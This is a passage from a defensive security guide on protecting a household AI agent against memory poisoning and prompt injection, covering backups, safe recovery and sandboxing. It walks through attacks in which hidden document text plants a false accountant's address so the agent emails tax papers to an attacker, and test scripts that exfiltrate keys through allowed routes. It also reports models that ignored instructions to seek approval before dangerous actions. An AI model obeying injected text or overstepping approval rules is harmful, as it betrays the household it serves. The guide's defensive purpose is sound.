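Until July 2024, ChatGPT's Mac app stored conversations in plain text where other programs could read them, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Mac App Stored User Chats in Plain Text* (2024). OpenAI issued an update after a developer pointed this out. INCIBE's *Vulnerabilidad en OpenAI ChatGPT (CVE-2024-40594)* (2024) rates the flaw's severity at only 2.3 out of 10. But an update can't encrypt copies that already exist, so a Mac backup from before the fix may still contain readable chats.

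### When every snapshot contains the false memory

Suppose a false account number from an email enters MEMORY.md on day 5. The owner discovers it on day 40, when the heating company asks about an unpaid bill. The backup job keeps the latest 30 nightly snapshots, the default for a backup skill listed by Implexa. Those snapshots cover days 11 to 40, and all of them contain the false number.

| Snapshots kept | Days covered on day 40 | Newest clean copy |
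|---|---|---|
| 30 daily | 11 to 40 | None |
| 7 daily and 4 weekly | Back to about day 12 at the earliest | None |
| 37 daily | 4 to 40 | Day 4 |
| 30 daily and 12 monthly | 1, and 11 to 40 | Day 1 |

The second row shows the schedule in claw-stack's *Auto Backup*, another add-on for OpenClaw. With daily snapshots alone, the owner needs 37 of them, which is the day of discovery (40) minus the day of poisoning (5), plus two. Monthly copies reach back much further and take less space. Twelve copies of the household's 187-megabyte store of text and embeddings take about 2.2 gigabytes.

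There is little evidence on how long a poisoned memory usually goes unnoticed. A false account number for a quarterly bill could easily go unnoticed for three months, so keeping monthly backups for a year seems reasonable. But full backups kept that long would also preserve chats the owner has since deleted. The owner can reduce this problem by limiting the monthly backups to the memory, settings and skills, with the tokens removed, and discarding copies of chats after 30 days.

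The poisoned snapshots can still help show what happened. If the false number is in MEMORY.md on day 11 but not on day 1, it was added between those two copies. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw's transcripts record the contents whenever the agent uses its own tools to write or edit a file, so the owner can look for when the agent saved the number and see what it had just read. A change made by a malicious script wouldn't appear in the transcripts.

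OpenClaw's separate activity logs could reveal whether someone had edited a transcript, because a tool call removed from the transcript might still appear in the log. In the version studied, OpenClaw stored these logs outside the home folder and deleted any older than 24 hours. The household's backup would have missed them, and OpenClaw would have deleted the originals well before day 40.

### What else a restore brings back

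OpenClaw's developers describe restoring an archive as "time travel", because permissions return to their old state along with the memory. Suppose the owner lost a phone on day 20 and removed it from the agent's paired devices. Restoring the full state from day 1 would put the phone back on the list, and whoever found it could presumably use it to connect to the agent. A person the owner had removed from the list of allowed senders could regain access the same way.

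Restoring an old `openclaw.json` could make a stolen gateway token valid again after it has been cancelled, because the gateway checks its token against its own settings. OpenAI checks its own keys, so it will still reject a cancelled one whatever is on the laptop.

Restoring a backup can also bring back old software. Restoring a full-disk image from mid-February 2026 would bring back a version of Ollama without the fix for Bleeding Llama, the same result as a rollback attack but without an attacker. OpenClaw's archives avoid part of this problem by leaving out downloaded runtimes and packages that the owner can reinstall. But they normally include the workspace and its skills, so restoring one may bring back a malicious skill that the owner has since deleted. A copy of Ollama's model folder could likewise contain a chat template that an intruder had altered.

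### Protecting the backups

A backup program should encrypt the files before they leave the laptop. Auto Backup encrypts them with a program called restic, uploads the result to Google Drive and keeps the password in the Mac's keychain, the operating system's encrypted store for secrets. Someone who broke into the Drive account would get only encrypted data. The owner also needs a copy of the password away from the laptop, perhaps on paper, because the family could be unable to open the backup if the laptop were stolen. Malware that obtains the password can read every old snapshot, including chats the owner deleted months ago.

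Rubín and Okta both recommend storing access tokens in the keychain, which is safer than a settings file. OpenClaw lets the owner replace a secret in its settings with a reference to one kept elsewhere. The owner has to do this for each credential, and OpenClaw's developers warn that it limits what the agent can read only after every supported credential has been moved. Old `.bak` files and snapshots will still contain the original token, so the owner should revoke it after the move and create a new one. A keychain may not stop malware on an unlocked laptop, since Rubín notes that encryption does little if an application opens its secrets to any program the user runs.

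Encryption doesn't stop an attacker from deleting a backup. An append-only backup accepts new snapshots from the laptop but doesn't let the laptop change or erase old ones. An offline copy, such as a USB drive the owner connects once a month, is out of reach the rest of the time. The case for both comes mostly from general experience with ransomware, and their value against a poisoned agent is inferred from that.

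The rule for deleting old snapshots can undermine append-only storage. If the storage keeps only the latest 30 snapshots, an attacker who runs the backup 30 times in an afternoon can push out every clean copy. Keeping snapshots by date avoids this. The owner should also delete old snapshots from another device, because malware on the laptop could otherwise misuse the delete command.

File hashes show whether a snapshot has changed since the backup program made it. OpenClaw's database snapshots come with a SHA-256 hash in a file beside the database. The owner should keep a second copy of the hash where an intruder on the laptop can't change it. A false memory already in the database when the program made the snapshot will pass the check.

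The owner also needs to know that a restore works. OpenClaw restores archives only into a new or empty folder, so a test can't overwrite the live system. Every few months, the owner could restore a copy, have OpenClaw check the databases, and open a few memory files. They shouldn't start the agent from the test copy, because its old scheduled tasks might run and its old WhatsApp keys might get out of sync with the live connection.

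### Recovering in a safe order

If malware has run on the laptop, the owner should use a clean device to cancel the old keys and log out all sessions. Rubín warns that changing browser passwords alone is no longer enough. New keys shouldn't go onto the laptop yet, because malware still running there would take those too. The rest of the recovery then goes in this order:

1. Save a copy of the damaged system for later investigation, then install current versions of the operating system, model server and agent from their official sources. After a malware infection, this means erasing the laptop first. The agent stays switched off.
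2. Create new credentials, including the gateway token, the model providers' keys, the mail login and the backup password. Pair each device again, and set a spending limit on any paid key.
3. Restore MEMORY.md from day 1, compare it with the version from day 40 and add back only the lines that someone in the household recognises as true. Check the agent's standing instructions, scheduled tasks and skills as well.
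4. Remove the email that planted the false number, then rebuild the vector store from documents the household trusts. At an assumed ten chunks a second, indexing all 40,000 would take a little over an hour.

The memory files have to be corrected before the index is rebuilt, because OpenClaw builds its memory index from them. If the false number is still in MEMORY.md, the new index will contain it. Rebuilding also removes embeddings of deleted documents.

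This order applies general practice for recovering from a break-in to a system with a memory. Gruber and Hilgert studied how to find traces of what an agent did, which helps with the third step, but they didn't test a recovery. It's also unclear how often a person reviewing 39 days of notes would miss a false one.

Before reconnecting mail or payments, the owner should ask the agent for the heating company's account number and compare the answer with an old paper bill. A model can give different answers to the same question, so one correct answer doesn't prove that the false number is gone. Searching the memory files and the new index for the false number is a better test.

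## Limiting what a compromised part can reach

After a careful recovery, the household is still exposed to new hostile documents. The owner can't keep all of them out, but can limit how far an attack spreads from the first part it reaches.

### One attack, followed through the system

Suppose the owner saves a heating firm's quote and asks the agent to summarise it. Hidden text in the quote makes the agent add a line to MEMORY.md that lists the attacker's email address as the family accountant's. A week later, the owner asks the agent to send the tax papers to the accountant. The agent collects the papers, takes the mail token from its settings file and emails them to the attacker. The firewall allows the connection because the agent uses the mail service every day. That night, the backup job copies MEMORY.md, including the false line.

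Several barriers could have stopped this attack.

| Step | Barrier | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the hidden text | A separate reading agent without tools or memory | The reader can't write to MEMORY.md |
| The agent changes MEMORY.md | A read-only folder | The change fails unless the owner makes it |
| The agent collects the tax papers | A separate user account without access to that folder | The agent can't open them |
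| The agent uses the mail token | A token that permits only reading mail | The mail service refuses to send |
| The papers leave by email | A rule on outgoing connections | Stops the email only if the rule also checks the recipient |
| The backup copies the false line | None | A log that the agent can't alter shows when the line appeared |

### Separate accounts, containers and virtual machines

When a program tries to open a file, the operating system checks the permissions of the account the program runs under. An agent with its own account can open only the files the owner has granted it access to, and the same limit applies to every program it starts. The limit on those programs matters because an agent program can inspect a command before running it but can't control what the command then does, as NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution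 Risk* explains.

A container shares the laptop's kernel, the core of its operating system, so malicious code could use a kernel flaw to escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes escape harder. NVIDIA recommends virtual machines for agents that run code and says the slowdown is often modest compared with the time the model takes to run.

These barriers don't protect folders that the owner shares with the agent. The household's agent needs most of the 5,000 documents to answer questions. It doesn't need the browser's saved passwords or the backup drive, and the owner could handle the tax papers without the agent.

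The barrier also has to surround the whole agent. NVIDIA warns that many products isolate only the tool that runs commands, while extensions and skill scripts often run outside it.

### Read-only folders

An agent that can write files may be able to run code even without a tool for running commands. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* gives the example of shell startup files, which the shell runs the next time someone opens a terminal. The owner should make startup files, skills and the agent's standing instructions read-only, and let the agent write only to a working folder from which nothing runs automatically.

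The operating system has to enforce this, because a rule written for the model doesn't restrict a malicious script. If MEMORY.md is read-only too, the script's attempt to change it fails.

### Outgoing connections and credentials

A firewall for an agent should block every outgoing connection except those on a short list. This prevents malicious code from sending files to an unknown server or giving an attacker remote control through that server. In NVIDIA's tests of company agents, such rules slowed the testers and made their attacks less reliable, because the testers had to work through the agent's chat.

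The testers could still talk some agents into revealing passwords and keys in the chat. A credential broker, a separate program that holds the real keys, prevents this. The agent sends its request with a placeholder, and the broker replaces it with the real key before forwarding the request. An attacker who copies the agent's files gets only the placeholder.

The attacker can still misuse the account through the agent, because the broker adds the key to any request its rules allow. The key's rights therefore need to be narrow as well. A 15-minute expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, but a compromised agent could ask the broker for another. If the token only permits reading mail, the agent can't use it to send the tax papers, however often it renews the token.

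### What OpenShell restricts

OpenShell, the open-source sandbox that NemoClaw uses, combines most of these barriers. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes four layers:

- **Files.** The Linux kernel makes system folders read-only and lets the agent write to its working folder and a temporary folder. The agent can't open anything else unless the owner lists it.
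- **Processes.** The agent runs without administrator rights, and the kernel refuses system calls that could help it escape.
- **Network.** OpenShell blocks all outgoing connections by default. Each exception names a server, a port and the programs that may use them.
- **Credentials.** A supervisor outside the sandbox holds the real keys and gives the agent placeholders.

The supervisor can also examine individual requests, so it can allow a read and block a write through the same service. But in the default "audit" mode, it only logs requests that break these finer rules and still forwards them. NVIDIA advises starting in this mode and switching to "enforce", which blocks those requests, once the rules work.

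When the owner approves a new server, OpenShell keeps it approved until someone deletes and recreates the sandbox. NVIDIA's own security testers advise against saving approvals, because an attacker can later exploit one that the owner gave for a good reason.

### How data left the sandbox without breaking a rule

*Thinking Outside The Box* (Pearl, 2026) tested an early version of NemoClaw with OpenClaw inside the sandbox. In one test, the user asked the agent to build a price tracker from a public code project. The project's installation script sent OpenClaw's settings file, including its keys, to the attacker through GitHub, a code-hosting site that the default rules allowed. In another test, a malicious package sent the user's command history through the chat service Discord every few minutes and added an instruction to SOUL.md that changed the agent's behaviour in later sessions.

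OpenShell enforced its rules correctly in both tests. The rules specified which program could contact which server, and the attacks used allowed combinations. OpenClaw recognised the first script as malicious only after the data had left, and it missed the second attack.

Pearl had to change four settings before the tests, including one that made Discord work. Later versions have resolved most of those gaps. NVIDIA replied that the attacks fell outside its vulnerability programme and that OpenShell exists to limit the impact of prompt injection. OpenShell did contain both attacks within the sandbox, but it didn't protect the keys inside.

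With placeholders, the same settings file should contain fewer usable keys, but the agent's documents could still leave by the same route. Restricting the household's own GitHub token wouldn't have helped, because the script used the attacker's token. A rule blocking all writes to GitHub would probably have helped if it was in "enforce" mode. A household that doesn't write code can remove GitHub from the list.

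Mail is harder to restrict because the agent has a legitimate reason to send it. OpenShell's rules for ordinary web services check the request type and the web address, but the recipient is usually inside the message. The owner would probably need a small mail program outside the sandbox that sends only to known recipients.

After the NemoClaw flaw, which let a web page alter the model from outside the sandbox, Luz of Oasis Security told SiliconANGLE that the damage an AI system can do depends on what it is authorised to do, not on how well it is isolated.

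### Separate agents for reading and acting

*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026) measures what happens when one agent reads mail and another sends it. The first agent can only store a summary, and the second sees only that summary. The test set was drawn from 22,899 hostile emails from an earlier public contest. It consists of the 649 emails (2.8 percent) that a single agent running GPT-5 mini obeyed.

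| Set-up | Successful attacks out of 649 |
|---|---|
| One agent | 649 |
| One agent, with a structured summary | 92 |
| Two agents | 2 |
| Two agents, with a structured summary | 0 |

The structured summary had fixed fields for the sender, subject, main points and requested actions. The first row is 649 because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked. Some would probably have failed if repeated without a defence, so the table somewhat overstates the improvement.

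Traces of the attack still reached 63.7 percent of the summaries in the full set-up. The sender didn't act on them, but Cheng and Tsao didn't test attacks written to survive summarising. They also didn't measure how many normal tasks the two agents completed.

### Logs the agent cannot alter

A log is reliable evidence of an attack only if the agent can't edit it. The program that checks the agent's actions should therefore write the log, under an account the agent can't use, and send a copy to another device.

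The agent shouldn't be able to read the log either. Pearl notes that malicious code in the sandbox could use OpenShell's connection log to learn which routes were open.

Logs can also lose entries by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) reports tests in which 9.7 percent of records disappeared when two programs wrote to the same log at once, and 31.3 percent when eight did. One program should therefore write all the entries.

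### How many attacks these systems stop, and what they cost

Relying on a model to restrict its own actions works badly. Jing told three commercial models to require approval before any dangerous action, and they still permitted 78.1 percent of them. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026), carefully written attacks got four models to misuse their tools in 90.6 percent of cases when the agents chose each step as they went, and in 79.1 percent when they planned first.

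Jing then put a policy checker and a sandbox between the agent and the operating system. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 98.3 to 7.7 percent. Without the sandbox, it was 30.8 percent. The system also refused 6 of the 54 harmless tasks, or 11.1 percent, but with so few tasks the true rate could easily be half or double that. Most of the benchmark used a simulated sandbox. Running 66 attacks against the real one gave a similar total, though the results for individual attacks often differed. The dangerous actions tested were mainly deletions, system changes and running downloaded programs, so the result doesn't show how well the system would stop an agent from emailing papers through an account it is allowed to use.

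Progent, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, restricts tool calls instead. A language model reads the owner's request and writes rules for it. If the request is to email the boiler's warranty date to the installer, the rules might allow a document search and mail to the installer's address. The model can propose new rules as the agent learns more. If *A*ₙ is the set of tool calls allowed at step *n*, Progent applies a change automatically only when

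*A*ₙ₊₁ ⊆ *A*ₙ

which means that the new rules allow nothing the old ones didn't. Ordinary code makes this check, so a hidden instruction can't influence it. Any other change needs approval, and only 6 percent of the changes did.

Progent cut successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on one public test set and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on another, with little effect on normal tasks. The researchers approved every expansion automatically, which favours the attacker. But the agent ran on GPT-4o, an old model. With Claude Sonnet 4, only 6.8 percent of attacks worked without Progent and 0.5 percent with it.

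Forged data is harder for Progent to stop, as results from Choi and colleagues showed. If the agent accepts a forged record that gives a new address for the installer, a rule built from that record will allow the email.

### Whether a useful assistant needs broad access

NVIDIA says that agents are most useful when they can read files, install packages and use credentials, and that the same access creates the risk. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of an attack on a coding agent that a read-only token would have stopped. But the user's next task was to fix a fault, which required write access.

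Rules written at the start of a task can also be wrong. *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to book the holiday flat that Bob recommended by email. If Bob's email links to a shared document with the details, rules based only on the request won't let the agent open the document.

An agent's access can change with each task. An employee usually gets one set of permissions for the whole job because resetting them for every task would be impractical. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can choose permissions each time. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested this with tasks from an invented company. It assigned each of 15 permissions one to three points according to risk, for a total of 31 points. Limiting permissions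 by department removed 27.9 percent of the points, leaving about 22 per task. Limiting them by task as well brought the total reduction to 84.4 percent, leaving about 5.

But about 21 percent of tasks lost at least one permission they needed, so an owner who made ten requests a day would see about two of them stall. Using Claude Haiku 4.5 to choose the permissions lowered that share to 11 percent but granted unnecessary permissions more often. Neither method met Noyan's standard of under 10 percent. The study counted permissions and did not run any attacks.

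Geambasu and colleagues propose handling common tasks with programs that are written and tested in advance and shared by many people. A booking program could not delete files, even if an email contained instructions to do so. The group has not yet shown that such programs would cover enough of what people ask for.

Owners also have to understand the limits they set. OpenClaw has separate allowlists for the whole system, each agent, each session and each tool. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* warns that the complicated order of precedence among these allowlists leads users to make mistakes or weaken the lists. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore argues for judging permission systems by the requests they wrongly refuse and the burden they place on users, as well as by the attacks they stop.

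Splitting the work between a reading agent and a sending agent is probably enough for a household. An agent with broad access is much less dangerous if it can't send data out, and the few tasks that need both abilities can wait until the owner is at the laptop.

### Which measures to take first

NVIDIA's top-ranked measure is controlling who may use the agent, because many of the company agents it tested accepted messages from any employee. The household's agent already accepts messages only from the family, so the table instead starts with the measures that give the most protection for the least effort. The order and the effort are estimates for the example system, and "limits" means that the attacker can still do some harm.

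| Rank | Measure | Attackers stopped or limited | Effort | Lost convenience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remove tools and accounts the agent doesn't need | Limits document authors, web pages and bad skills | Minutes | Almost none |
| 2 | Keep servers on loopback and require a long token | Stops devices on the network and most web pages | An hour | Phones need extra setup |
| 3 | Encrypt the disk and backups | Stops someone with a copy of the disk | An hour | The owner must keep a recovery key safe |
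| 4 | Run the agent under its own account, with instructions and skills read-only | Limits document authors, web pages and bad skills | An afternoon | The owner makes lasting changes by hand |
| 5 | Use narrow tokens held outside the agent | Limits document authors, web pages and bad skills | An hour per account | Some tasks stop for permission |
| 6 | Allow outgoing connections only to listed servers | Limits document authors and bad software | An afternoon, then upkeep | New sites fail until the owner adds them |
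| 7 | Separate the reading and sending agents | Stops many attacks by document authors | A weekend | The owner passes some facts across |
| 8 | Keep an offline backup and a log on another device | Stops nobody, but helps with recovery | An hour, then a monthly task | Little |
| 9 | Move the agent into a virtual machine | Limits bad software that exploits the kernel | A weekend | Slower, with awkward file sharing |
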